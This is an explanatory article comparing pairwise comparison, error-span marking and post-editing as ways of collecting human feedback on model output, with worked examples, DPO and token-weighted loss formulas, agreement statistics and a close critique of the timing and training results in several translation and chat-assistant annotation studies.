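# Annotation cost, agreement and noise in text editing and pairwise comparison

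## Three ways to record a human judgment of a text

Human feedback means people's judgments of a language model's output, which developers use to train the model further. Developers usually collect it through pairwise comparison, where an annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and says which is better. The two main alternatives are span marking and correction. In span marking, the annotator highlights the parts of a single response that are wrong, disliked or liked, without changing the wording. In correction, the annotator rewrites the faulty parts. Translators have long corrected machine output this way, which they call post-editing, so much of the careful measurement of how long correction takes comes from translation rather than from chat assistants.

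A choice between two responses conveys one bit of information. A mark also shows where the fault is, and a correction adds the words that should replace it. Both take extra work, because the annotator has to find the fault and, for a correction, write the replacement. Two editors may also change the same text in different ways, so some of the extra information may be noise.

### One response, three records

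Suppose a user asks why February sometimes has 29 days, and a model answers in 60 words:

> A year lasts about 365 days and six hours, so a calendar of 365 days drifts away from the seasons. To correct the drift, the calendar adds one day to February every five years. Century years are special: they gain the extra day only when 400 divides them evenly, so 2000 was a leap year and 1900 was one too.

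The answer has two errors. The extra day comes every four years, not five, and 1900 was not a leap year. The other 57 words can stay as they are.

For a pairwise comparison the annotator also needs a second response, say this one:

February has a 29th day in leap years, which come every four years. The extra day keeps the calendar in line with the seasons.

This response is less detailed and omits the rule for century years, but it avoids both mistakes. The annotator's choice is recorded with the prompt and the two texts. If the second response wins, the record doesn't identify "five" or 1900 as mistakes. If the annotator prefers the fuller answer or overlooks its errors, the 60-word text is recorded as the preferred one, with both mistakes still in it.

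For span marking, the annotator sees only the first response and highlights word 33 ("five") and words 59 and 60 ("one too"). The file stores the text once, plus two pairs of positions. *Correct Me If You Can* (Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler, 2020) used this basic form for translations, with annotators clicking on or dragging across the incorrect words. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators highlighted liked and disliked spans in both of two responses, ticked reasons from a fixed list, could add a note, and then chose between the responses, so span marking and pairwise comparison can be done in one session.

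Kreutzer and colleagues point out that annotators who mark errors cannot highlight a missing word or show that words are in the wrong order. If the response had ended "and 1900 was a leap year", the error would be the missing "not", and the annotator could only highlight something next to the gap.

In correction, the annotator changes "five" to "four" and "one too" to "not". The file stores the original text and the corrected text, which is 59 words long.

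| Task | What the file holds | Information about "five" |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | Prompt, two responses, the winner | None |
| Span marking | Prompt, one response, positions of the marked words | It is wrong |
| Correction | Prompt, original text, corrected text | It is wrong, and "four" is right |

### From the record to a training example

A choice converts directly. The winner and the loser, together with their prompt, form one preference pair.

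A correction converts to a preference pair almost as directly, with the corrected text as the preferred response and the original as the rejected one. Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024), in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, call such preferences reliable by construction, because the editor writes the new text to improve on the old one. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, build pairs the same way from corrected segments of image descriptions. The two texts in the leap-year pair differ in a few words, whereas the two responses in the comparison differ nearly everywhere.

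A correction also yields labels for single words. A program lines up the two texts and finds the cheapest way to turn one into the other:

| Original | every | five | years … 1900 was | one | too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected | every | four | years … 1900 was | not | – |
| Label | kept | substituted | kept | substituted | deleted |

A substitution counts as a deletion from the original and an insertion in the corrected text. The original therefore has 57 kept words and three deleted ones, and the corrected text has the same 57 plus two inserted ones. Real systems compare tokens, the words or word pieces that a model reads and writes.

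Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj (2023), in *Improving Summarization with Human Edits*, took this approach with clinical notes that doctors and scribes had edited. Their software did not log keystrokes, so they inferred the edits from the finished texts. In one example, "patient takes one aspirin daily" becomes "patient doesn't want to take aspirin". Only "patient" and "aspirin" count as kept, because "takes" and "take" are treated as different words. A "deleted" label therefore shows only that the editor's text no longer has the word at that place, not that the word was a mistake. Yao and colleagues then trained the summarizer to make deleted words less probable and kept and inserted words more probable, with a separate weight for each kind of label.

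A correction can also be split into smaller pairs. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) describes making each edit its own pair at the point of the error. In the leap-year example, the first 32 words would be the context, "four" the preferred continuation and "five" the rejected one.

Marks offer two routes. The first turns them straight into numbers. Kreutzer and colleagues give each word $\hat{y}_t$ of the machine's own output a weight $\delta_t$, and train the model to maximize

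$$\sum_t \delta_t \log p_\theta(\hat{y}_t \mid x, \hat{y}_{<t}),$$

where $x$ is the source text, $\hat{y}_{<t}$ the words before position $t$, and $p_\theta$ the probability under the model. With weights of 1 for unmarked words and 0 for marked ones, training reinforces the 57 good words and ignores the three bad ones. With +0.5 and −0.5 it also pushes the bad ones down. No second text is necessary, but nothing in the sum favors "four" over "six".

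The second route gives the marks to a language model as an instruction, and the model writes the fix. CH-Wang and colleagues prompt the model that wrote the response to repair the disliked spans one at a time, from left to right, and take each pair of consecutive versions as a preference pair. The leap-year response would yield two pairs, because the first repair would produce a version with "four" and the second a version with both "four" and "not". *Prompting Large Language Models with Human Error Markings for Self-Correcting Machine Translation* (2024) instead applies the idea at inference time. The model receives a translation with the wrong terms marked, along with similar marked and corrected examples, and returns a corrected translation.

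### Who writes the fix after a mark

"Marking" can thus refer to procedures that take quite different amounts of work. If people both highlight the faults and rewrite them, they do the work of a correction plus the highlighting. If a second person does the rewriting, that person also has to read the prompt and the response. The highlighting explicitly links each fault to its repair, a link that can only be guessed from a diff.

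If a model does the rewriting, the human work ends with the last highlight. The rest takes only computation, but it adds a risk that pure correction does not have. The model may replace "five" with "six", or deal with 1900 by dropping the clause, and the resulting pair then labels a change as an improvement when no person has approved it. To catch untidy edits, CH-Wang and colleagues measure how much the text changes at each step, and they discard and regenerate chains that change several places at once. This checks only the form of the edits, and they concede that an intermediate version might even be worse than the one before it. Marking time can therefore be compared fairly with correction time only if the model's fixes are good enough to go unchecked. Otherwise, the marking time should include the time someone spends reading the fixes.

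### The DPO loss, without and with token weights

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced, trains a model on preference pairs directly, without first fitting a separate model to score responses. Its starting point is the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical account of comparisons. Each response has a hidden reward, and the probability that people prefer one response to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards. DPO then reads the reward off the language model itself, as the logarithm of how much more probable the response has become since training began. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, call this logarithm

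$$r(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen copy from before training. With $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, r(y_w) - \beta\, r(y_l)\big)\big].$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, the constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the frozen copy, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs. The loss falls as the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one. Pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order have the most influence on training.

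A language model writes one token at a time, so the log-probability of a response, and with it $r(y)$, is a sum over its tokens. With the shorthand

$$r_t(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

for the change at token $t$, the weighted form is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{weighted}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \sum_t a_t^{w}\, r_t(y_w) - \beta \sum_t a_t^{l}\, r_t(y_l)\right)\right].$$

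If every weight $a_t$ is 1, the loss reduces to plain DPO. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) derive a loss of this form in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*. They use weights that sum to 1 and multiply them by the response length, a factor already included in $a_t$ above.

The weight sets how hard training pushes on a token. At the start of training, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so every $r_t$ is zero and the push on each token's log-probability is $\beta/2$ times its weight. With $\beta = 0.1$ and equal weights, that is 0.05 for every token. If the 60-word response lost the comparison, training pushes "February" down as hard as "five". *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) objects to plain DPO because a rejected response is rarely entirely wrong, and equal weights penalize its correct parts too.

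Using the pair from the correction removes part of the problem. The first 32 words and their context are the same in both texts, so their terms cancel exactly. The 25 kept words after the first edit do not cancel, because they follow "four" in one text and "five" in the other. Training therefore raises the probability of "years" in one context and lowers it in the other, though the editor intended neither change.

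Weighting tokens by the diff addresses this. Deshmukh, Bock and colleagues (2026), in *Projected Distillation*, give changed tokens a weight of 1 and all others 0, so in the example only "four" and "not" go up and only "five", "one" and "too" go down. Yu and colleagues keep every token but multiply the weights of the corrected ones by a factor $\gamma$ greater than 1, then divide by the total weight. If $\gamma$ were 5, the two inserted words would carry about 15 per cent of the weight in the corrected text (10/67) instead of about 3 per cent (2/59). *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise uses a diff to find the differing tokens and adjusts their share of the reward.

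Huang and colleagues explain that the weights also scale the penalty for moving away from the frozen copy, so the model can drift more on tokens with low weights. The loss also constrains only the relative probability of the two texts, so Deshmukh and colleagues add a second term that directly raises the probability of responses the model already gets right.

Many recent methods have to estimate these weights because a comparison alone does not contain them. *Se-DPO* (2026) lists teacher models, contrasting pairs of models and prompted self-evaluation among the sources. Huang and colleagues take the weights from the model's own attention, and Dutulescu and colleagues take them from the direction in which each rejected token would move the model's parameters. A person who marks or corrects a text supplies a version of the same information, and how useful that is depends partly on how well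 a model can estimate it.

### Kappa, alpha and TER

Two annotators who choose between responses by tossing coins will agree half the time. Kappa removes this luck from the agreement rate. With $p_o$ the observed rate and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Suppose two people judge 100 pairs of responses, agree on 70, and each pick the left-hand response half the time. Chance agreement is 0.5, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.40. Fleiss' kappa extends this to more than two annotators by counting the pairs of annotators who agree on each item. When four people split three to one, three of the six pairs agree, so the observed agreement on that item is 0.5.

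Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can count large differences more heavily than small ones, which suits quantities such as the share of words that an annotator marked. Suppose one annotator marks 0, 20 and 40 per cent of the words in three sentences, and another marks 10, 20 and 30 per cent. The squared differences are 100, 0 and 100, so the observed disagreement is their mean, 66.7. The expected disagreement is the mean squared difference across all possible pairings of the six values, which is 400, so alpha is 1 − 66.7/400, or 0.83. If the second annotator had marked 30, 20 and 10 per cent, the expected disagreement would still be 400 because the six values are the same, but the observed disagreement would rise to 600 and alpha would fall to −0.5, which is worse than chance.

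Translation edit rate (TER) is the smallest number of word edits that turns one text into another, divided by the length of the target text. An edit inserts, deletes or substitutes one word, or moves a block of words. The leap-year correction takes two substitutions and one deletion, and its target has 59 words, so TER is 3/59, or about 0.05. Researchers often multiply by 100 and report 5.1. In translation research the target is usually an independent human translation, and a low TER means that the machine translation is close to it. When the target is an editor's own correction, TER measures how much of the text the editor changed, whether or not the changes were necessary.

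## Marking errors compared with correcting them: a study of ten translators

Marking errors should be faster than correcting them, since the annotator doesn't have to write anything. Kreutzer and colleagues measured the difference in what they call the first user study of error marking. Earlier researchers had only simulated marks, by comparing machine translations with independent human ones. The group also trained a translation system on the marks and on the corrections to see which improved it more. Kreutzer (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Translation*, gives extra tables and control runs for the same experiment.

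### Ten annotators, 300 sentences each

Eight of the ten annotators were students of translation or interpreting and two were students of computational linguistics, so "translators" is a loose description. All were native German speakers with advanced English. Each worked online through 300 English sentences from TED talks, which a general-purpose system had translated into German. They corrected 100 translations, marked the errors in another 100, and chose between the two methods sentence by sentence for the last 100. The study repeated another 15 sentences to measure how well annotators agreed with each other and with their own earlier answers. Each annotator received a flat fee of 100 euros, and the work took between two and four and a half hours.

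The researchers split each of the 30 talks into a beginning, a middle and an end and gave each part to a different task, so the three tasks covered the same talks. Apart from the repeats, each sentence received either a correction or a marking, but not both, according to *HumanMT*, Heidelberg University's public release of the data. The study therefore compares 1,035 corrected sentences with 1,042 different sentences that were marked. The machine translations were of similar quality in both sets.

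### Time and effort

Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking one and needed 42 more clicks and keystrokes. Kreutzer and colleagues also fitted a linear mixed-effects model, a regression that estimates the effect of the task while allowing for differences between annotators, talks and sentence lengths. In that model, correcting took 42 seconds longer than marking (p = 0.01).

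If correcting takes five times as long as marking and the difference is 42 seconds, marking takes about 10.5 seconds and correcting about 52.5. These times are rough because the ratio comes from raw averages and the 42-second difference comes from the model. They imply about two and a half hours of work per annotator, which fits the reported range.

The translations averaged 17 words, so an annotator who spent 10.5 seconds marking a sentence read about 34 words of English and German and marked two of them. That is close to ordinary reading speed and leaves little time for a second look. When correcting, annotators changed four or five words per sentence. Marking took about 5 seconds per word marked and correcting took about 12 seconds per word changed, so part of the fivefold difference in time per sentence arises because annotators changed more words than they marked.

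The order of the tasks is a weakness, because everyone corrected first, marked second and chose freely third. When they began marking, the annotators had already had about an hour and a half to get used to the interface and the system's typical mistakes. If this practice alone had made them 30 per cent faster, unpractised marking would have taken 15 seconds, and the ratio would have been 3.5. Tiredness could also have shortened the marking times, if it made people skim. Practice probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since typing a replacement takes time whoever does it, but in a fair test, half of the annotators would have started with marking. The third block allows a partial check, since its corrections came after practice with both methods, and Kreutzer notes that the data include detailed logs.

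The study's instructions banned dictionaries, which may have narrowed the gap instead. In ordinary work, a corrector would often look up a term that a marker could just highlight.

Kreutzer and colleagues' own measurements contradict their conclusion that marking required "several orders of magnitude" less effort than correcting. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and correcting took five times as long as marking. The largest ratio they report is a factor of 20, in clicks and keystrokes per character (0.6 for correcting and 0.03 for marking).

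When they had the choice, the annotators marked 61.9 per cent of the sentences. Six of the ten said afterwards that they generally preferred correcting, although all of them had noticed that marking was faster. Because the fee was flat, marking also paid more per hour. The most common rule they described was to correct when words were missing or out of order and to mark when single words were wrong. But on the repeated sentences, their choices of method matched no better than chance (alpha −0.008).

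### Agreement on how much was wrong

| Task | Alpha, same annotator twice | Alpha, between annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Marking | 0.522 | 0.201 |
| Correcting | 0.820 | 0.542 |
| Free choice | 0.775 | 0.473 |

Correcting looks much more reliable than marking here, which surprised the researchers. But they computed alpha from the share of words each annotator marked or changed in a sentence, regardless of which words those were. If one annotator highlights only "five" in the 60-word leap-year answer and another highlights only "1900", this alpha counts them as agreeing completely, because both marked one word in 60. Kreutzer adds that the share leaves out insertions.

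She also cautions that annotators marked few words, so the shares vary less. Less variation lowers alpha even when the disagreements stay the same size. For example, the two annotators' marks on three sentences gave an alpha of 0.83. If the first had marked 0, 10 and 20 per cent of the words and the second 10 per cent every time, the gaps between them would have been just as large, but alpha would have been only 0.17. This effect could explain some of the difference between 0.201 and 0.542. All of these figures also rest on 15 sentences from one short talk.

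*Prompting Large Language Models with Human Error Markings for Self-Correcting Machine Translation*, a later study by the same group, measured both kinds of agreement. Three professional translators with experience in information technology marked the same trial sentences, 43 of which all three completed. Alpha was 0.306 on the share of words marked and 0.466 on which words they were. The translators agreed better on where the errors were than on how bad each sentence was, so the 0.201 from 2020 may also understate agreement on the marks themselves. The researchers then discussed the results with the translators and gave each of them 500 new sentences. Two of the three now marked a much smaller share of the words, one dropping from 25 to 10 per cent and the other from 17 to 9. The sentences were different, but a drop of that size suggests that an annotator's threshold for calling a word wrong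 is easy to change.

### Needless changes and missed errors

Annotators in the 2020 study changed 26.1 per cent of the words when correcting and marked 12.5 per cent when marking. The gap is wider for whole sentences. They left 273 of the 1,042 sentences (26.2 per cent) unmarked, but only 3 of the 1,035 (0.29 per cent) uncorrected.

Kreutzer and colleagues attribute part of this to over-editing. The system translated the source sentence "It was a thick forest" as "Es war ein dicker Wald". "Dicker" is the wrong word for "thick" here, and replacing it with "dichter" would have been enough. The annotator wrote "Es handelte sich um einen dichten Wald", which also replaces the plain "Es war" with a more formal phrase that requires a different case.

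The rest of the gap comes from marking. Some of the 273 unmarked sentences must have had faults that nobody can highlight, and others had faults that the annotator overlooked. A flat fee rewards annotators for submitting a sentence unmarked if it looks all right. The translators therefore changed at most about a quarter of the sentences unnecessarily. The figure of 0.29 per cent is also not typical of post-editing, since the editors behind the data that Berger and colleagues used left 6.4 per cent of the German translations and 56.7 per cent of the Russian ones unchanged.

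Correctors also missed errors of meaning. In one sentence the system had changed the name of a program, "cadnano", to "Caboano", and the annotator left the error in place even though the correct name was on the screen in the English text. In another, a speaker says "I look at the chemistry of the ocean today", meaning the ocean as it is now. The system's translation connected "today" with "look", and the annotator followed that reading and wrote that the speaker studies the chemistry of the seas daily. Kreutzer and colleagues call this a "telephone game" effect, in which the fluent machine translation misleads the editor, especially when something more obvious needs fixing elsewhere in the sentence. Neither method helps when annotators lack information, such as whether the speaker who says "I am a nomadic artist" is a woman, which German has to express.

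The marks also missed some errors. The translation of "They would ordinarily support fish and other wildlife" omitted "ordinarily", and the marked version does not show the omission. Annotators asked for a way to mark missing words and wrong word order. The instructions for the 2024 study addressed only word order, by telling translators to mark any word they would have to move.

These examples illustrate types of error. The researchers chose the corrections because they differed from the reference translations and did not count how often each problem occurred, so the study gives no rate of missed errors for either method.

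The corrections brought the text closer to independent translations by 1 point of TER. Kreutzer and colleagues caution that correctors keep much of the machine's structure and word choice, so a comparison with references can undervalue good corrections. *StalePO* (2026) measured this tendency in English–Hindi data, where post-edits were closer to the output of the old system that the editors had worked on (mean TER 0.426) than to the output of a newer model (0.517).

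### Training on marks and on corrections

The group then continued training the translation system on the annotated sentences. For corrections, training raised the probability of the corrected text. For marks, training used the weighted sum over the system's own words, with weights of either 1 and 0 or +0.5 and −0.5. The scores below compare the results with independent translations. Better results have lower TER scores and higher BLEU and METEOR scores. BLEU counts shared word sequences, and METEOR is more lenient about wording.

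| Training data | TER | BLEU | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 58.6 | 23.9 | 42.7 |
| All corrections | 57.4 | 24.6 | 44.7 |
| One fifth of the corrections | 57.9 | 24.1 | 44.2 |
| Marks, weights 1 and 0 | 57.5 | 24.4 | 44.0 |
| Marks, weights +0.5 and −0.5 | 57.4 | 24.6 | 44.2 |
| Random marks | 58.1 | 24.1 | 43.5 |
| One score per sentence, from corrections | 57.4 | 24.6 | 44.7 |
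| One score per sentence, from marks | 57.6 | 24.5 | 43.8 |
| System's own output, correction sentences | 57.4 | 24.6 | 43.9 |
| System's own output, marking sentences | 57.8 | 24.1 | 43.7 |

The system trained on marks did as well as the one trained on all the corrections on TER and BLEU, and only the METEOR difference was significant. Collecting all the marks took about as long as collecting one fifth of the corrections. The system trained on that fifth did worse than the one trained on marks on two measures and equally well on the third, so marks were slightly better for about the same annotation time.

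The last two rows, which Kreutzer adds, make the result harder to interpret. They show the system trained on its own unedited translations as if they were correct. On the sentences that annotators had corrected, this method, which needs no annotation, matched training on the corrections exactly on TER and BLEU and did worse only on METEOR. Most of the measured gain may therefore come from further training on the language of TED talks, with the human edits adding little that these scores can detect. Training on the marks did better than training on the system's own output for the same sentences, by 0.4 points of TER and 0.5 points of both BLEU and METEOR, though all these differences are small.

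As a control, a program marked words at random, each with a probability of one half. It therefore penalized about half of all words, four times as many as the annotators did. A fairer control would have placed as many marks as the annotators did, but at random. Even the random marks beat the baseline significantly on all measures except BLEU. This again suggests that much of the gain did not come from the labels.

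Reducing each correction to a single score for the whole sentence did not worsen results on any of the three measures, and reducing the marks to a score worsened them slightly. Taken at face value, this means that knowing which words were corrected did not help training. However, the formula for the score, as printed, sets the weight of every word in a sentence to the share of words that the annotator marked or changed, which would give the worst translations the largest weight. This may be a misprint for the share left alone. If it isn't, the results are even weaker evidence about the value of the human labels.

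Kreutzer and colleagues also had three bilingual raters compare about 120 translations from each retrained system with the baseline's. The raters judged 64 per cent of the marking system's translations and 65.2 per cent of the correction system's to be at least as good as the baseline's. The marking system won 43.0 per cent of comparisons and lost 36.4 per cent, while the correction system won 49.1 per cent and lost 34.7 per cent. Kreutzer and colleagues report 300 comparisons. If that means 300 independent comparisons per system, the standard error of each lead is about 5 points. The correction system's lead of 14.4 points is then fairly solid, but the marking system's lead of 6.6 points could be luck, and so could the difference between the two leads.

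### The crossover at 20,000 seconds

The researchers plotted TER against annotation time for random subsets of 125 to 875 sentences. They concluded that marking becomes more efficient than correcting once total annotation time reaches about 20,000 seconds, or five and a half hours.

This does not fit the other numbers. At 10.5 seconds each, all 1,042 markings took about 11,000 seconds, and the largest subset in the plot took about 9,200, so the marking data would have run out long before the crossover. To fill 20,000 seconds, each marking would have needed 19 seconds. If a correction took 42 seconds longer than that, it would have taken only 3.2 times as long as a marking. If it instead took five times as long, each correction would have taken 96 seconds and 875 corrections would have taken 84,000, but the time axis in Kreutzer's version of the plot runs only to about 60,000.

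The comparison with one fifth of the corrections also conflicts with the 20,000-second figure, since marks already did as well or better at around 11,000 seconds. The researchers may have extended a trend line past the end of the marking data. Either way, the figure is not a safe basis for planning an annotation budget.

### What the group did next

Kreutzer trained two further models on the annotations, one to correct translations and one to mark their errors. The automatic corrector, which started from a large pretrained language model, improved the baseline's output to 56.6 TER and 26.4 BLEU, the best BLEU score in the experiment. The automatic marker classified 87 per cent of words correctly in validation, but a program that called every word correct would do about as well, because annotators marked only 12.5 per cent of words. The marker did poorly on the wrong words, and training on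 its marks did not help.

Her thesis then let a model decide what feedback to request for each sentence. The model could ask for a correction or for error marks, have the system train on its own output, or skip the sentence. Its reward was the improvement in translation divided by the cost of the feedback, which was simulated from reference translations. The model learned to mix the options, and its strategy resembled a simple rule that usually repeats the best option so far and sometimes tries another at random, regardless of the sentence. The annotators had also shown no shared pattern in their choices of method.

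*Prompting Large Language Models with Human Error Markings for Self-Correcting Machine Translation* (2024) used marks to guide a language model's revisions. Without marks, Llama 13B, a small open model, changed 7.3 per cent of the words that translators considered wrong in its own translations. With marks it changed 14.8 per cent. The researchers checked 100 sentences by hand, choosing those with the most edits to marked words, and judged 67 per cent correct with marks and 32 per cent without. GPT-3.5, a stronger model, revised Llama's translations. It changed 76.7 per cent of the marked words without seeing the marks and 78.4 per cent when it saw them. Seeing the marks also reduced its changes to unmarked words from 15.9 to 13.9 per cent. Both models are now old, and the GPT-3.5 result is probably the better guide to current ones, because marks help less when a model can find most of the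 errors itself.

Berger and colleagues found a possible reason why corrections gained so little in the 2020 experiment. The system was trained only on the corrected text, with no information about which words the annotator had rejected. When they trained a newer model on corrected text alone, using English–German post-edits, the faulty originals became more probable along with the corrections, because the two texts are so similar. Adding a preference loss, which widens the gap between the two probabilities, raised the share of test sentences where the model favored the correction from 62 to 69 per cent. Estimated translation quality rose much less, from 95.6 to 95.9 on an automatic 100-point scale.

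## Marking spans compared with choosing between responses: two studies

Correcting a translation took about five times as long as marking its errors. But developers of chat assistants mostly ask people which of two responses is better, so for them the relevant measure is how much longer it takes to mark spans than to choose a response. Two research groups have timed both tasks, and both report that marking takes almost no extra time.

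### Six minutes for either task

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, collected both marked spans and choices between responses for the same questions. These were ambiguous factual questions, such as when the Rams football team moved to St. Louis, and each came with Wikipedia passages that covered the answer. T5-large, a small language model, wrote the responses. The researchers picked 15 workers for both tasks after reviewing about 70 entries to a qualifying test on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each task took about 6 minutes per question and paid about $1.65, or $16.50 an hour.

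In those 6 minutes, a worker marking spans saw one response to the question, while a worker comparing responses saw four and judged all six possible pairs. Workers comparing responses could declare ties and did not have to point out errors.

The time a worker would have needed to compare two responses depends on how much of the 6 minutes was spent reading the question and the passages. If that reading took 2 minutes, each of the four responses took 1 minute, and comparing two would have taken 4 minutes. If the reading took no time, comparing two would have taken 3 minutes. On these assumptions, marking one response took one and a half to two times as long as choosing between two.

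But workers in the marking task did more than highlight faulty spans and sort them into five kinds. They also highlighted the sentences in the passages that the response should have used, sorted those into three kinds, and rewrote the response to fix everything they had marked. Wu and colleagues don't time the rewriting separately. In the translation study, rewriting took much longer than marking, so the marks alone may have taken well under 6 minutes. The two differences bias the comparison in opposite directions, so the equal times don't settle whether marking spans or choosing between responses takes longer.

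In both tasks, the researchers also showed workers a human-written answer so that everyone would interpret the question the same way. Such an answer takes about 15 minutes to write, according to the original dataset's creators. Both tasks would probably have taken longer without it.

### Agreement, reward models and final models

Two workers marked the same 300 responses. They seldom agreed on the exact boundaries of a span, so Wu and colleagues measured agreement over larger units. The workers agreed on whether a sub-sentence (a stretch of text between commas or semicolons) was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent in 83 per cent of cases, on whether a sentence contained a factual error in 92 per cent, and on whether a response was missing anything in 85 per cent.

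These percentages are not corrected for chance agreement. Workers found 75 per cent of all responses incomplete, and 48 per cent of the sub-sentences used for training had a relevance error after the researchers discarded very short marks. If the 300 responses had similar rates, kappa is about 0.60 for completeness and 0.66 for relevance. The 92 per cent agreement on factual errors may partly reflect chance, because two workers who rarely mark anything will agree on most sentences. Wu and colleagues also say that workers agreed more on each kind of mark than on the comparisons, but they give no figure for this.

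They then trained reward models, which learn to predict human judgments and score a language model's output during further training.

| Reward model | What it predicts | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Whether a sub-sentence has an error | 69.6 |
| Factuality | Whether a sentence has an error | 77.8 |
| Completeness | Which of two responses leaves out less | 70.9 |
| Preference | Which of two responses workers preferred | 57.2 |

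Only the completeness and preference models are alike enough to compare, since both pick one of two responses and would be right half the time by guessing. The preference model did little better than guessing, although it had up to about 17,000 comparisons to learn from (six pairs for each of 2,853 training questions). Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that overall judgments of long texts are more ambiguous than judgments of one specific fault. That is plausible, but it concerns what workers judged, not whether they marked spans or chose between responses. Workers who chose the more complete of two responses, without highlighting anything, might have produced labels that were just as easy to learn.

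The researchers used the reward models to train T5-large by reinforcement learning, then had workers compare the results on 200 test questions. The workers rated the model trained on marks better on 61 questions (30.5 per cent) and worse on 49 (24.5 per cent), with ties on the rest. The standard error of the difference is about 5 points, so the 6-point lead could be luck.

On completeness, the model trained on marks won 19.5 per cent of comparisons and lost 9.5 per cent, a difference that is harder to attribute to chance. It also made fewer errors of relevance and fact. But these measures favor it, because its reward models were trained to detect exactly these faults and the same workers looked for them under the same protocol. The overall preference is a harder test for it, because the other model was trained directly on such preferences.

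Sorting the marked errors into kinds did let the researchers train a separate reward model for each kind and decide how much each should count, which a single overall preference doesn't allow. Raising the weight on relevance from 0.3 to 0.4 cut the average response length from 99 to 75 and improved the relevance score, but the scores for factuality and completeness fell.

### 455 seconds against 419

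The claim that marking adds almost no time to a comparison rests mainly on CH-Wang and colleagues, who report times for choosing with and without marks. They had GPT-4.1 write deliberately demanding questions about Yelp reviews, news articles, Wikipedia pages and research papers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, wrote two responses to each question. In a pilot, three annotators explained their highlights in their own words, and the researchers turned these explanations into 20 reasons for liking a span and 19 for disliking one. Four new annotators then did the full task.

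The annotators highlighted 1,303 disliked and 145 liked spans in 277 responses and ticked 5,520 reasons. The highlights covered about 115,000 words, an average of 79 words each, which is longer than the whole leap-year answer. Spans of that length mark a paragraph or a list item, so the time they took is a poor guide to how long an annotator would need to find and highlight the single word "five".

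Annotators took 455 seconds per pair of responses when they marked spans as well as choosing, 9 per cent longer than the 419 seconds they took when they only chose. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that the gap is small because annotators who only choose must still read the question and both responses closely and work out what they think of them.

The amount of reading supports this. The highlights alone cover about 830 words per pair, or fewer if they overlap. Reading 830 words at four words a second takes nearly three and a half minutes, about half of either total. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) tracked people's mouse movements as they chose between responses and found that people re-read a response in roughly half of all trials. Highlights might save some of that re-reading.

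### Forty ticked boxes in 36 seconds

At the reported rates, annotators made about ten highlights and ticked about 40 boxes for each pair of responses. After each highlight, a window opened with a list of reasons, and the annotator ticked the ones that applied and pressed "Save". That makes about 60 actions in 36 extra seconds, or 0.6 seconds per action, with no time left to read the list. The instructions also asked for reasons for liking or disliking each response as a whole. The marking must have taken more than 36 seconds, so either it saved a good deal of time elsewhere or the two totals are not comparable.

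Marking spans could have saved annotators time when choosing between responses. The instructions told them to choose last and to consider their marks, so they had already done much of the weighing up by then. Annotators who haven't marked anything have to do all of it when they choose.

The second possibility is impossible to rule out, because CH-Wang and colleagues describe only the full task. They do not say who made the plain choices behind the 419-second baseline, how many choices there were, whether those annotators saw the same responses, or whether they had to write a reason for their choice, as annotators did in the full task. They logged the time spent on each item and dropped extreme values to reduce the effect of breaks, but they do not report how much the times varied. If each average came from 100 items with a standard deviation of 200 seconds, the 95 per cent interval for the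 difference would run from about 19 seconds faster with marks to 91 seconds slower.

A smaller doubt is whether the paper's figure of 277 refers to responses or pairs. The paper lists 277 annotated responses, which would make at most 138 separate pairs, but it also reports 277 pairs for the training condition based on plain choices. If the 277 are pairs, each received about five highlights and 20 ticks, and 36 seconds would be tight but possible.

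CH-Wang and colleagues cite one earlier experiment, reported by Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) in *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, and say that it too found little additional burden. Eisner worked on both papers. In the 2007 experiment, four annotators judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, highlighted the evidence for a given verdict, or did both, with 50 reviews for each task. For three of the four, doing both took between 1.6 and 2.4 times as long per kilobyte of text as judging alone. For the fourth, it took 4.5 times as long. Zaidan and colleagues describe this as a low overhead and give the typical factor as two, which is an increase of 100 per cent, compared with 9 per cent in the later study.

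The two results are closer in seconds than in percentages. The fairest figures from 2007 come from the two paid students, who used the same tool and saw the tasks interleaved so that practice would not favor one of them. Their extra time works out to roughly 7 to 10 seconds per highlight, so ten highlights would take 75 to 100 seconds. If each of the 40 ticks took one more second, the total would be 115 to 140 seconds, or about 30 per cent on top of 419 seconds. For the total to be only 36 seconds, the marks would have to shorten the final decision by about a minute and a half. That might just be possible for a difficult choice between long texts, but nobody has measured it.

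### More recent timings

No study from 2026 seems to have timed choices with and without span marking on the same responses, but several experiments cover part of this comparison.

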